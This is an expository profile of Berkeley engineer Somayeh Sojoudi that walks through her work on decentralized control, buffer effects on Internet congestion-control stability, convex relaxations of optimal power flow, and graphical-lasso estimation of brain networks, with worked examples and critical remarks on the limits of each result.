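# Somayeh Sojoudi: a career from control theory at Caltech to two engineering departments at Berkeley

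## How was Sojoudi trained, and what did she study at Caltech?

Somayeh Sojoudi works on control theory, optimization and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, where she is an associate professor in both the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences and the Department of Mechanical Engineering. According to the IEEE Systems Council's profile *Somayeh Sojoudi*, she became a 2026 Fellow of the IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers.

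### Feedback, non-convex problems and guarantees

Control theory studies how to use measurements of a changing system to choose inputs that make it behave as wanted. Someone adjusting a shower does this by feeling the water, turning the tap, and using the new temperature to decide the next turn. This loop from measurement back to input is called feedback. It can overshoot when there is a delay. Hot water takes a few seconds to travel up the pipe, so a bather who keeps turning the tap while the water is still cold gets scalded, then turns it back too far and gets cold. Engineers call a loop stable if such swings die out and unstable if they grow.

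Optimization is the search for the best choice that a set of constraints allows. In a convex problem, any solution that beats all nearby ones is also the best overall. In a non-convex problem, such a solution may be far from the best, and an algorithm that only moves to better nearby solutions can get stuck there. One way around this is a convex relaxation, an easier problem made by loosening the original constraints. Every choice that was allowed before is still allowed, so the relaxation's optimum is at least as good as the original's and provides a bound on it.

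Suppose we want to minimise a function over the rim of a circle of radius 1. The rim is not a convex set, because a straight line between two points on it leaves it, but the whole disc is. Minimising over the disc instead is a convex relaxation of the problem. If the function rises steadily in one direction, its minimum over the disc lies on the rim, so the relaxation is exact, meaning that its optimum equals that of the original problem. If the function is the squared distance to a point 0.2 from the centre, its minimum is 0 over the disc but 0.64 on the rim, so the relaxation gives a correct lower bound that is not much help.

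A provable guarantee is a theorem that a method works whenever certain conditions are met, even in cases no one has tried. It might show, for instance, that a relaxation is exact or a loop is stable. In an interview with the *Berkeley Science Review* (Glazer, *Clarity of Thought*, 2020), Sojoudi said she wants methods with such guarantees for safety-critical uses like transportation and energy. But a guarantee covers only systems that satisfy its assumptions, and part of her doctoral work concerns a stability guarantee whose assumptions did not hold for real networks.

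### Tehran and Montreal

Sojoudi earned her bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Shahed University in Tehran. She already liked control theory, but she told Glazer that she specialized in electronics because it had more courses. She then moved to Canada for a master's degree at Concordia University in Montreal, where she had trouble choosing between the two subjects. Because she knew less about control, she read advanced books on it before deciding. She chose it for its mathematics and its range of applications, from cars and airplanes to systems biology. In the IEEE Systems Council's *WiSE Feature Interview*, she describes her master's as her first research in systems engineering.

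Her advisor was Amir Aghdam, and she did much of the work with Javad Lavaei, another Concordia researcher. They studied how to control systems that are too large or too spread out for one controller to receive every measurement. *Control of Continuous-Time LTI Systems by Means of Structurally Constrained Controllers*, by Lavaei and Aghdam, gives the example of spacecraft flying in formation in deep space, where communication between craft is extremely expensive and some craft may not receive certain measurements. Lavaei and Aghdam represent the restriction as an information flow matrix, which has a one wherever an input may depend on a measurement and a zero everywhere else.

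The restriction can make a system impossible to stabilize. The motion of a linear system is a sum of patterns called modes, each of which grows or decays at its own rate, and feedback is meant to make the growing ones decay. A fixed mode is one that no linear, time-invariant controller of the permitted structure can change. For example, suppose a quantity grows by itself, only station 1 can act on it, and only station 2 can measure it. If nothing station 2 does affects what station 1 measures, no pair of local controllers can stop the growth, although a single controller with access to both stations could. Lavaei and Aghdam proved that a controller of the permitted structure can stabilize the system if and only if none of the fixed modes is unstable.

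They also showed how to find these modes when the controllers' information overlaps. For example, if station 1 may use only the first measurement and station 2 may use both, the method copies the first measurement and assigns the copy to station 2. Each station then has its own set of measurements, so the older theory for fully separate controllers applies.

Sojoudi then asked which lines of communication between local controllers would remove a system's unwanted fixed modes. In the minimal case, one line from station 2 to station 1 is enough. In *Optimal Information Flow Structure for Control of Interconnected Systems* (2007), Sojoudi, Lavaei and Aghdam represented the system as bipartite graphs, which have two groups of nodes and links only between the groups, and derived a combinatorial algorithm to find the communication structures that remove the modes. The journal version, Sojoudi and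 Aghdam's *Overlapping control systems with optimal information exchange*, appeared in 2009, after she had left for Caltech.

The three collected this line of research in a book of about 190 pages, *Structurally Constrained Controllers* (2011). Its early chapters cover how to find fixed modes, how much computing time this takes, and how to remove them by adding communication. Judging by the chapter list, later chapters cover how to imitate a centralized controller with local ones, how to choose inputs and outputs for a large system, and how to keep control when the system's parameters are uncertain. They had worked on that last problem since Concordia. *Robust Stabilizability Verification of Polynomially Uncertain LTI Systems* (Sojoudi, Lavaei and Aghdam, 2007) studied whether a controller of a given structure can stabilize a system whose parameters are known only to lie in some region.

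### The dissertation

At Caltech, Sojoudi joined the program in Control and Dynamical Systems. She told Glazer that she valued its emphasis on broad, interdisciplinary research. She defended her dissertation, *Mathematical Study of Complex Networks*, on May 15, 2013. John Doyle supervised it and sat on the committee with Richard Murray, Steven Low and Mani Chandy. In the acknowledgements, she thanks Murray for a collaboration on fault-tolerant controllers and Low for introducing her to communication networks.

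The dissertation treats three real networks and two abstract ones as problems of control and optimization. The first part examines whether statistics of brain activity can reveal which regions are connected. The second is about congestion on the Internet, and the third is about running a power grid at the lowest cost. The two abstract problems grew out of the third part. One concerns flows through a network that loses some of what it carries, and the other concerns how the structure of a non-convex problem, represented as a graph, can make its relaxation exact. The Internet part is the closest to control theory in the narrow sense, since its central question is whether a feedback loop is stable.

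### Why buffers can destabilize the Internet's traffic control

When data arrive at a link faster than the link can send them on, they wait in a buffer. If the queue gets too long, the network delays or loses packets. Congestion control prevents this through feedback, with senders adjusting their rates in response to signs of congestion along their routes. Doyle and Low had worked on it for years before Sojoudi's dissertation. *Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks* (2003), one of their papers with Paganini and Wang, presents control laws with provable properties for fluid-flow models, which treat data as a continuous flow instead of separate packets.

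The standard theory begins with an optimization problem. Each source $s$ sends at a rate $x_s$ and gains a benefit $U_s(x_s)$ from it, and the aim is to maximize the total benefit without exceeding the capacity $c_l$ of any link $l$. No one can solve this centrally, because no one knows all the routes and benefits. So each link sets a price $p_l$, each source adds up the prices along its route to get $q_s$, and both adjust. In the primal-dual algorithm, with all gains set to one,

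$$\dot x_s = U_s'(x_s) - q_s, \qquad \dot p_l = y_l - c_l,$$

where the dot means rate of change and $y_l$ is the sum of the rates of all sources that use the link. A source speeds up as long as the benefit of a bit more data exceeds the price, and a link's price rises as long as demand exceeds capacity. Earlier work had proved that this settles at the best allocation from any starting point.

The scheme is attractive in practice because a queue seems to follow the same equation as the price, growing by what comes in minus what goes out, so the queue can serve as the price. With one choice of gain, the price equals the queueing delay, which a sender can estimate from the round-trip time of its packets without any message from the routers. But this works only if the flow arriving at each link is $y_l$, the sum of the original source rates, and Sojoudi points out that most fluid models assumed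 this. Each queue changes the flow that passes through it, so links further along generally receive a different flow.

One of her examples has just two links. Sources 1 and 3 enter link 1, and source 3 continues to link 2, where source 2 joins it. While the queue at link 1 grows, some of source 3's data is stuck there. Let $\theta$ be source 3's share of that growth. As long as neither buffer is empty, the queue at link 2 changes at the rate

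$$\dot b_2 = x_2 + x_3 - c_2 - \theta\,(x_1 + x_3 - c_1).$$

The older models leave out the last term. With it, source 1 affects the queue at a link it never uses. For a general network she derives

$$\dot b = \Phi^{-1}(Rx - c),$$

where $R$ records which source uses which link and $\Phi$ records how much of the growth in each queue consists of data bound for each later link. The shares depend on the order in which routers serve waiting data, and the older models amount to replacing $\Phi$ with the identity matrix. This can be a very poor approximation. In a ring of four links with four flows, each crossing three links in a row, the flow that skips link 1 still enters the equation for link 1's queue with a coefficient of −3/8. Sending more on that flow shortens the queue, because it holds up other data on their way to link 1.

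The example that shows instability has seven sources and six links with capacities of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Source 1 crosses all six links, source 7 crosses the first five, and the others cross shorter stretches. The benefits are logarithmic, with weights between 5 and 15. In the best allocation calculated from these figures, sources 2, 3, 4 and 6 send at a rate of 10, source 1 at about 7.3, source 5 at about 22.7 and source 7 at about 2.7, and every link is full.

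The problem is easiest to see at link 2. Link 1 has a queue, so it sends on exactly 10 units however fast sources 1 and 7 transmit. Their traffic continues to link 2, where source 2 joins, so link 2 receives $10 + x_2$ and its queue depends only on source 2. The same happens at links 3, 4 and 5, where each queue depends only on the source that joins there. Source 1's price still includes all these queues, so it slows down when they lengthen, even though this does nothing to shorten them. The price therefore no longer reflects how a source's own sending affects the network.

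Near the best allocation, the system has six eigenvalues (numbers that give the growth rates of its modes) with positive real parts, so its swings grow. The fastest-growing pair is $0.406 \pm 1.772i$, so a disturbance roughly quadruples with each swing. When Sojoudi set the rates 0.1% above their best values in a simulation, they oscillated widely. The shares $\theta$ were constant here, but the network is also unstable when routers serve each flow in proportion to its arrival rate.

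Her general theorem for constant shares shows that if any eigenvalue of the matrix $R^T\Phi^{-1}R$ is complex or negative, the primal-dual algorithm is unstable for some logarithmic benefit functions. The proof multiplies all the benefits by the same small factor, which leaves the best allocation unchanged but weakens the damping in the loop until it can no longer suppress the oscillation. In practice $\Phi$ is very likely to be non-symmetric, so complex eigenvalues are to be expected. However, the theorem doesn't show that a network with ordinary benefit functions will oscillate, and the simulations are of the fluid model, not of real routers.

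The equations also assume that no buffer ever runs empty, but Sojoudi shows that this assumption does not cause the instability. If the network were stable, a small enough disturbance would leave all the queues close to their positive resting values, so no buffer would run empty and the assumption would hold. But the network is unstable under that assumption, so it cannot be stable.

The finding is narrower than the dissertation's abstract suggests. Both unstable examples are of the primal-dual algorithm, although she writes in the abstract that the well-known algorithms, in the plural, may lose stability. She reports finding no unstable case of the dual algorithm, in which sources jump straight to the best rate for the current price instead of moving towards it gradually, and she conjectures that it is almost always stable. She proves that, with constant shares, the dual algorithm is stable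 from any starting point if $\Phi + \Phi^T$ is positive definite.

Her remedy is to change the price that sources respond to from $R^Tp$ to $R^T\Phi p$, where $p$ is still the list of queue lengths. Each link's price is then its own queue plus the traffic queued upstream that is on its way to it. In the two-link network, link 2's price would be $b_2 + \theta b_1$. The new price $\Phi b$ changes at the rate $\Phi\dot b = Rx - c$, which is exactly the equation in the standard theory, so the old stability proof applies. In practice, each flow would carry a running total of its share of the queues it has passed and report it to each link, and returning acknowledgements would collect the resulting prices for the sender.

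This loses some of the appeal of queue-based prices, because senders can no longer rely on round-trip times alone and routers have to track each flow's share of the queue. The new rule can also require negative queue lengths. The queues should settle at $\Phi^{-1}p^*$, where $p^*$ is the list of best prices, and some entries of $\Phi^{-1}p^*$ can be negative. In the seven-source network, the second queue would have to settle at about −0.5. Sojoudi's solution is for each link to subtract a fixed amount from the queue length it reports, so that senders keep the buffers filled. With an offset of 20 at each link, all rates and queues in the seven-source network converge.

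Sojoudi published a first version, *Effect of buffers on stability of Internet congestion controllers* (2011), with Low and her advisor, Doyle, two years before her defence. The journal article, *Buffering Dynamics and Stability of Internet Congestion Controllers*, appeared in December 2014.

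## What did she and Javad Lavaei prove about power grids?

Javad Lavaei, who had worked with Sojoudi at Concordia, was her most frequent early co-author. According to the American Automatic Control Council's *Javad Lavaei*, he earned his bachelor's degree at Sharif University of Technology and his master's at Concordia. He finished his doctorate in 2011 in the same Caltech program as Sojoudi, then spent a year as a postdoc at Stanford. He taught at Columbia from 2012 to 2015 and then moved to Berkeley's Department of Industrial Engineering and Operations Research. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Javad Lavaei* lists him as an associate professor there.

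In his dissertation, *Large-Scale Complex Systems*, Lavaei (2011) had already shown that an efficient method can solve practical cases of a power grid problem that researchers had studied for 50 years with little success. He traced the method's success to the physics of transmission lines. He left open which grids the method is sure to work on, a question that three chapters of Sojoudi's dissertation address.

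### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the problem of meeting electricity demand at the lowest cost within the physical limits of the grid. Each generator has a minimum and maximum output, each line can carry a limited amount of power, and the voltage at each bus (a point where lines, generators and consumers connect) must stay within a range. Researchers have worked on the problem since 1962, and grid operators solve some version of it every 5 to 15 minutes.

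Voltages determine how much power flows down each line, so an operator cannot choose the flows directly. In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at a bus has a size and an angle, which engineers combine into one complex number. The power on a line depends on products of the voltages at its two ends, so requiring power to balance at every bus gives a set of quadratic equations. The voltages that satisfy these equations generally form a non-convex set, which may be in separate pieces.

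Sojoudi gives an example with three buses and a total demand of 270 MW. The voltage has the same magnitude at every bus, and one generator costs 5 per unit of output while the other costs 1. A local solver in MATPOWER, a toolbox for power-system calculations, returned a plan that costs 1502.64, but the best plan costs 602.20. The solver's plan runs the expensive generator at about 273 MW and loses about 141 MW in the lines, compared with about 50 MW for the best plan. When she let the voltages range from 0.8 to 1.2, the best cost fell to 338, but the solver returned the same plan. She calls that plan physically meaningless, and an engineer would probably notice the error, but a local solver can also stop at a plan that looks reasonable and costs too much.

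### Replacing products with a matrix

The method is a convex relaxation that removes the products. Suppose we want to minimise $2x_1x_2$, where $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are each at most 1. The minimum is −2, reached for example at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$.

Now write $W_{11}$ for $x_1^2$, $W_{22}$ for $x_2^2$, and $W_{12}$ for $x_1x_2$, and arrange them in a symmetric matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}W_{11}&W_{12}\\W_{12}&W_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

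The problem is now to minimise $2W_{12}$ with $W_{11}\le 1$ and $W_{22}\le 1$, which is linear in $W$. However, most matrices don't come from a pair of numbers in this way. Those that do are positive semidefinite, meaning that they have no negative eigenvalues, and have rank at most one, meaning that all their columns are multiples of a single column. The relaxation keeps the first condition, which is convex, and drops the second, which isn't. The result is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that computers can solve efficiently.

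A two-by-two symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries are not negative and $W_{12}^2\le W_{11}W_{22}$. So $W_{12}$ can't go below −1, and the relaxed optimum is −2. The relaxation is exact, and its solution has rank one, so we can read $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$ off the matrix.

With three numbers this can fail. Suppose we minimise

$$2(x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3)$$

under the same limits. At best two of the products are −1 and the third is 1, because two of any three nonzero numbers must share a sign. The true optimum is therefore −2. In the relaxation, the objective is the sum of all nine entries of $W$ minus its diagonal. The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix never have a negative sum, and the diagonal adds up to at most 3, so the objective is at least −3. It reaches −3 when $W$ has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else.

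That matrix has rank two, so no three numbers produce it. In effect, the relaxation replaces each number with an arrow of length 1 and each product with the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Three arrows can point 120 degrees apart, so that every cosine is −1/2, but the arrows that represent numbers can only point left or right.

If we reverse the signs and minimise $-2(x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3)$, the relaxation gives the correct minimum. Setting all three numbers to 1 gives −6, and the relaxation can't go lower because no off-diagonal entry can exceed 1.

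### Signs and cycles

Sojoudi turns this pattern into a theorem in Chapter 6 of the dissertation. She draws a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables whose product appears in the problem. Each edge carries its product's coefficients from the objective and constraints. For real variables, the relaxation is exact if all coefficients on each edge have the same sign and every cycle has an even number of positive edges. The theorem also assumes that the objective and constraint functions never decrease when a product term increases.

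The two-variable problem passes because it has no cycle. For a triangle with one coefficient $c_{ij}$ on each edge, the test is $c_{12}c_{13}c_{23}\le 0$. The first triangle fails because all three edges are positive, and the reversed one passes because none are.

The proof builds a real solution from a relaxed one. It gives each $x_i$ the size $\sqrt{W_{ii}}$, then picks signs so that neighbors have opposite signs across a positive edge and equal signs across a negative one. Every product term is then as low as the relaxation allows, so the real solution's objective value is no higher than the relaxed one's. On a graph without cycles, we can pick these signs one node at a time. Around a cycle, the sign flips at every positive edge, so the signs are consistent only if the cycle has an even number of positive edges.

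A problem can fail this test and still have an exact relaxation. For example, the triangle $2(10x_1x_2+2x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$ has three positive edges, but its true and relaxed optimums are both −22. Mixed signs on an edge can make even a cycle-free problem very hard. Sojoudi shows this by taking an NP-complete problem, whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, and writing it on a star-shaped graph with two coefficients of opposite sign on each edge. The relaxation of a cycle-free problem still has a solution of rank two or less, which can serve as a starting point for an approximate answer.

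Voltages are complex numbers, so the coefficients in a power grid are complex too and have directions instead of signs. The matching condition is that all the coefficients on an edge lie on the same side of some line through zero. Transmission lines meet it because they are passive, meaning that they can lose power but can't generate it. When Sojoudi writes out the active and reactive power at the two ends of a line, the four coefficients all have a real part of zero or less. (Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth.)

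### Radial and meshed grids

Local distribution networks are typically radial, meaning they have no loops, while transmission networks are usually meshed, meaning they do. Sojoudi's main theorems about both types assume that over-delivery is allowed, so a bus may receive more power than it needs and waste or store the rest. This assumption turns each power balance equation into an inequality.

With that allowance, Sojoudi proves that the relaxation is exact for every radial grid, for all loads, all physical limits and all convex cost functions. Her proof starts from any solution of the relaxation. For a line between buses $l$ and $m$, the relaxation guarantees only that $|W_{lm}|^2\le W_{ll}W_{mm}$, while actual voltages make the two sides equal. She increases the real part of $W_{lm}$ until the two sides are equal. Because the line is passive, this reduces the power that must enter it at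 each end. The generators still produce the same amount at the same cost, so some buses may now have a surplus, which is why the proof must allow over-delivery. Finally, she sets the voltage at one bus and works outward along the branches to find the rest.

In a meshed grid, that last step can fail. The matrix entries determine the angle between each pair of neighbouring voltages, and these angles must add up to zero around every loop. A phase shifter, a transformer that adds an adjustable angle, can absorb the mismatch. Sojoudi picks a spanning tree, a set of lines that connects all the buses without forming a loop, and puts a phase shifter on every line outside it. The relaxation is then exact, again with over-delivery. Farivar and Low (2012), in *Branch Flow Model*, reached a similar result at Caltech from different equations. Their relaxation is exact for radial grids if loads have no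 upper bounds, and their method for meshed grids also needs phase shifters only outside a spanning tree.

This can take many phase shifters. A standard 30-bus test grid has 41 lines, so 12 of them lie outside any spanning tree. Sojoudi suggests adding virtual phase shifters, which exist only in the model, so the real grid may not be able to carry out the computed plan. On the 30-bus grid with quadratic costs, the optimum is 576.90 without phase shifters and 573.59 with them, a difference of about 0.6%. A single phase shifter on one well-chosen line lowers the cost to 573.92. She left for future work the question of how close such solutions generally are to the true optimum.

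The theorem also makes the computation faster. With enough phase shifters, the two-by-two condition on each line can replace the requirement that the whole matrix be positive semidefinite. In a test on the 30-bus grid with linear costs, this cut the solution time from 9.3 seconds to 0.4.

### Doing without over-delivery

Sojoudi argues that over-delivery rarely matters in practice. Lines lose power and generation costs money, so a least-cost plan seldom delivers more power than is needed, although it may when lines are congested. Chapter 5 removes the allowance for over-delivery for a narrower version of the problem.

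She calls this version generalized network flow. Let $p_{ij}$ be the power entering a line at end $i$ and $p_{ji}$ the power entering it at end $j$, which is negative if power comes out there. The two add up to what the line loses. Physics ties them together through an equation $p_{ji}=f_{ij}(p_{ij})$, and Sojoudi assumes that $f_{ij}$ is convex and decreasing. The cost at each node is convex and rises with the node's injection, the net power it puts into the network. Her relaxation replaces the equation with

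$$p_{ji}\ge f_{ij}(p_{ij}),$$

so a line may lose more power than it really would.

Sojoudi proves that this always gives the right injections if the original problem has a solution, though the flows it gives for individual lines are sometimes wrong. The proof relies on the fact that if a network can physically produce two sets of injections, one of them no larger than the other at any node, it can also produce everything in between. Once the optimal injections are known, a second calculation has to find real flows that match them.

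To apply this to a grid, she holds the sizes of the voltages fixed. As the angle between the two ends of a line varies, the pair of flows traces out an ellipse, and the part she needs is where one flow is a convex, decreasing function of the other. The flows stay on that part if the angle is at most

$$\tan^{-1}(b/g),$$

where $g$ and $b$ describe how the line conducts active and reactive power. The limit is 45 degrees if $b/g$ is 1 and about 79 degrees if it is 5. Sojoudi notes that the ratio is normally above 5, while operators normally keep the angle below 15 degrees and very rarely let it reach 30.

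The angle condition is mild, but the other assumptions are more restrictive. The grid must still be radial or have enough real or virtual phase shifters, and the result assumes fixed voltage magnitudes, which operators adjust in practice. Sojoudi writes that the conclusions hold over some range of voltages but omits the details, so the result doesn't fully replace the theorems that allow over-delivery.

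### Where exactness fails

In the three-bus grid, the relaxation is exact for any limit on the active power between buses 2 and 3. But Sojoudi acknowledges that it can fail under a tight limit on apparent power, which combines active and reactive power. In *Convex Relaxation for Optimal Power Flow Problem* (2015), Madani, Sojoudi and Lavaei began with meshed grids whose loops are triangles that share no lines. They showed that the relaxation's success depends on how one models line capacity.

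In early tests, the relaxation was exact on standard grids with 14, 30, 57, 118 and 300 buses, but results were worse on larger collections of test cases. According to *Inexact Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019), earlier research had found convex relaxations inexact for most available cases. An inexact relaxation still gives a lower bound on the cost, but its solution doesn't correspond to any set of real voltages, so an operator would need another method to turn it into a workable plan.

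The relaxation can also fail on radial grids when over-delivery isn't acceptable. *Nondegeneracy and Inexactness of Semidefinite Relaxations of Optimal Power Flow* (2014) presents a radial grid on which the relaxation is inexact for most of the load patterns tested. It also identifies loads for which allowing over-delivery guarantees a solution that violates the real power balance. In those cases the theorem holds, but for a different problem from the one the operator needs to solve. The paper warns against generalizing from this one grid.

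*A Study on the Strong Duality of Conic Relaxation of AC Optimal Power Flow in Radial Networks* (2018) tested a simpler relaxation on a real 56-bus distribution system in Southern California. Over random settings of the local generators, 98.5% of cases had a non-negligible gap between the relaxation and its dual problem, and the largest gap was 5.29%. The gaps became negligible once the researchers modified the grids to meet the paper's conditions. A grid without loops is therefore not enough to make these relaxations reliable in practice.

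### Prizes and practical use

Sojoudi and Lavaei won the 2015 Prize for Young Researchers from the Optimization Society of INFORMS, the main international society for operations research. They won for "Exactness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Nonlinear Optimization Problems with Underlying Graph Structure" (2014), which covers the same theory as chapter 6. Fatma Kılınç-Karzan also won the prize that year, for a separate paper. INFORMS (2015) praised Sojoudi and Lavaei for extending Lavaei's work on power flow to a broad class of optimization problems and for deriving necessary and sufficient conditions for exactness. In the dissertation, those conditions concern the relaxation's solution, so one can check them only after solving the relaxation. The sign and cycle conditions are easier to use because one can check them in advance, but they are only sufficient.

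The paper on meshed grids won the 2016 Best Publication Award in Energy from the INFORMS section on energy, natural resources and the environment. INFORMS's *Javad Lavaei* lists the award, and UTA's *EE's Madani Wins INFORMS ENRE Best Paper Award* (2016) confirms the paper and the year. The paper's first author, Ramtin Madani, was by then an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Arlington.

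In 2020, Sojoudi told Glazer that this line of work could save the power industry billions of dollars a year and help grids run safely with a lot of renewable energy. She attributed the estimate to "our study" without naming it or explaining the calculation. The estimate can't be derived from the exactness theorems, because the savings depend on how far operators' current plans are from the best ones. She also said that adoption would take years because changes must pass through layers of state and federal regulation, although "several big steps" had already been taken.

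Researchers have kept working on these relaxations. Sabancı University's *Burak Kocuk recieved Best Publication Award in Energy* (2019) reports that the 2019 INFORMS energy award went to another paper on relaxations of optimal power flow, a few months before the interview. IISE's *Energy Systems (ES) Division Best Track Paper Award* lists a 2025 prize for a paper on a proxy for the semidefinite relaxation. Sojoudi and Lavaei still work together on power systems, and both advise Brock, a Berkeley doctoral candidate who applies optimization and game theory to the grid. None of this shows that a grid operator uses the relaxation to decide which generators to run.

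## How did she get from brain networks at NYU to a post at Berkeley?

In the first part of her dissertation, Sojoudi studied how to infer the connections between brain regions from measurements of their activity. She went to NYU Langone Medical Center to pursue this problem, and kept working on the same methods after she moved to Berkeley.

### Correlation and direct dependence

The simplest way to map a brain network is to connect any two regions whose activity is strongly correlated, but two regions can also be correlated through a third. If region 1 influences region 2, region 2 influences region 3, and each of these pairs has a correlation of 0.5, then regions 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.25 even with no direct connection.

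The covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of variables varies together. If every variable has a variance of 1, its entries are the correlations. Its inverse separates direct from indirect dependence. In this example,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&0\\-2&5&-2\\0&-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

For normally distributed variables, the zeros in the corners mean that once we know the activity of region 2, region 1 gives no further information about region 3.

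In practice we have only a sample covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$, from a limited number of measurements. Random error makes almost every entry of its inverse nonzero, and with fewer measurements than variables it has no inverse at all. The graphical lasso deals with both problems by choosing the matrix $S$, an estimate of the inverse, that minimises

$$\operatorname{trace}(S\Sigma_s)-\log\det S+\alpha\sum_{i,j}|S_{ij}|.$$

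The first two terms measure how badly $S$ fits the data. The last is a penalty that pushes small entries to exactly zero, and a larger $\alpha$ generally leaves fewer connections. The problem is convex, but choosing $\alpha$ is difficult and solving it can take a long time. Sojoudi chose the $\alpha$ that gave the fewest connections while still leaving a path between every pair of nodes.

### A circuit with known wiring

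No one has a complete wiring diagram of a living human brain to check such an estimate against. Sojoudi therefore tested the graphical lasso on electrical circuits, reasoning that the brain has electrical properties too. In her model, heat makes every resistor produce a small random current. Let $Y$ be the circuit's admittance matrix, which has a nonzero entry for two different nodes only if a resistor connects them. Up to a constant, the noise currents $N$ have covariance $Y$, and the voltages are $V=Y^{-1}N$. The covariance of the voltages is $Y^{-1}YY^{-1}=Y^{-1}$, so the inverse covariance matrix is $Y$, which shows the exact wiring.

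This works because resistors conduct equally well in both directions and respond at once. Connections between brain regions may do neither, so the circuit tests can't show whether the brain is this kind of network.

In her main example, nodes 1, 2 and 3 each connect to node 4 through a resistor of value 1, and all four nodes connect to the ground with conductance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=4$, the graphical lasso needed only four voltage samples to find all three real connections, though it also added a false one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it failed even when she gave it the exact covariance matrix. At $\alpha=0.01$ it connected every pair of nodes, and at $\alpha=2$ the false connections had a strength of about 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the real ones.

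She linked the failure to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The condition number is 2 when $\varepsilon=4$ and 401 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. When it is high, the matrix is ill-conditioned, and small changes to the matrix can change its inverse a lot. In this circuit, a weak connection to the ground lets all four voltages drift up and down together. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, inverting her admittance matrix gives a correlation of 0.98 between connected nodes and 0.96 between unconnected ones. With $\varepsilon=4$, the correlations are 0.17 and 0.03.

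Sojoudi later derived optimality conditions, in *Equivalence of Graphical Lasso and Thresholding for Sparse Graphs* (2016), that show how the penalty creates false connections. In the solution, each variance is higher than the measured one by $\alpha$, and each covariance can differ from the measured one by at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$, the covariance between node 4 and each outer node falls from 24.9 to 22.9, while node 4's variance rises from 25.2 to 27.2. If the outer nodes interacted only through node 4, the covariance between two of them would now have to be $22.9^2/27.2$, or about 19. But the measured value is 24.7, and the method can lower it only to 22.7, so it adds false connections to account for the difference.

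Her modified version applies the penalty to the entries of $S-\beta I$ instead of $S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This leaves the penalty on connections unchanged but pulls the diagonal entries towards $\beta$ instead of zero. With four samples from the ill-conditioned circuit, $\alpha=5.4$ and $\beta=2$, the modified version recovered exactly the three real connections. But $\beta=2$ was a good guess, since the true diagonal entries are 1.01 and 3.01. She gives no rule for choosing $\beta$ when the circuit is unknown.

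### Three brains

Sojoudi then tried both versions on resting-state functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track brain activity while a person lies in the scanner without a task. The data set covered 20 healthy people, with 134 measurements of 140 regions in the right hemisphere for each person. She analyzed the data from three of the 20 people.

| Subject | Connections, graphical lasso | Connections, modified version | Connections in both graphs |
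|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 987 | 608 | 595 |
| 2 | 764 | 540 | 540 |
| 3 | 998 | 688 | 680 |

The modified graphs of all three people have 62 connections in common. With 9,730 possible pairs among the 140 regions, three random graphs of these sizes would share only two or three. So the method is probably detecting something real, although features of the scanning that affect everyone could account for part of the overlap. But the 62 are only about a tenth of each person's connections, and three people are too few to tell how much of the rest is individual variation and how much is noise.

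She concluded that the modified version outperforms the original because its graphs are sparser. Sparsity doesn't show that the graphs are more accurate, and she had no known brain network to compare them with. In *Graphical Lasso and Thresholding*, Fattahi and Sojoudi (2017) later wrote that each person's scans were too limited to be informative and pooled the data from all 20 people.

### NYU Langone

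Sojoudi told Glazer that a project she joined in the last year of her doctorate, combining neuroscience, optimization and machine learning, led to her time at NYU. There she worked with neurologists and neuroscientists on epilepsy and other neurological disorders. One aim was to see how brain interactions differ between people with epilepsy and healthy people. She didn't describe any findings in the interview. Her earlier trial suggests why the comparison is hard. The estimated networks of healthy people already differ a lot from one another, so a difference between a patient and a healthy person may not be due to the disease.

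The dates of her time at NYU are approximate. She defended her dissertation in May 2013, and *Equivalence of graphical lasso and thresholding for sparse graphs* (Sojoudi, 2014), a conference paper from autumn 2014, lists her affiliation as NYU Langone. (The library record gives the author's first name as Samira, but the title and abstract match her 2016 journal article.) She was at Berkeley by June 2016, when that article came out. Glazer calls her a "researcher" at NYU and gives no more exact title.

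### When thresholding is enough

The 2014 and 2016 papers are about thresholding, a shortcut that keeps the strongest correlations and discards the rest, which takes very little computing. It gives the right answer in the three-region example because the direct correlations are 0.5 and the indirect one is only 0.25, even though it seems like the mistake that the inverse covariance matrix is meant to avoid.

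In the 2016 article, Sojoudi proved that thresholding gives the same graph as the graphical lasso if the lasso's solution $S$ meets two conditions. For every connected pair, the entries in $S$ and $S^{-1}$ must have opposite signs. And no unconnected pair may have a larger entry in $S^{-1}$, ignoring signs, than a connected pair. The proof uses the same optimality conditions as before. For a connected pair $(i,j)$ and an unconnected pair $(p,q)$, they give

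$$|\Sigma_{ij}|=|(S^{-1})_{ij}|+\alpha,\qquad |\Sigma_{pq}|\le|(S^{-1})_{pq}|+\alpha.$$

So the connected pairs are also the ones with the strongest correlations.

She argued that the conditions should hold when $\alpha$ is large, because the off-diagonal entries of $S$ are then small, and she proved that they always hold for a first-order approximation of $S^{-1}$. But checking them for $S^{-1}$ itself requires solving the graphical lasso first, which is the computation the shortcut was meant to avoid.

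In one set of 100 random problems with 30 variables, the two methods gave identical graphs in more than 75 cases and differed by at most two connections in the others. On the fMRI data, where each graph had 139 connections, the two methods' graphs were over 90% similar for all 20 people. In one run on a simulated circuit with 100 nodes and 180 connections, the graphs shared 178 connections.

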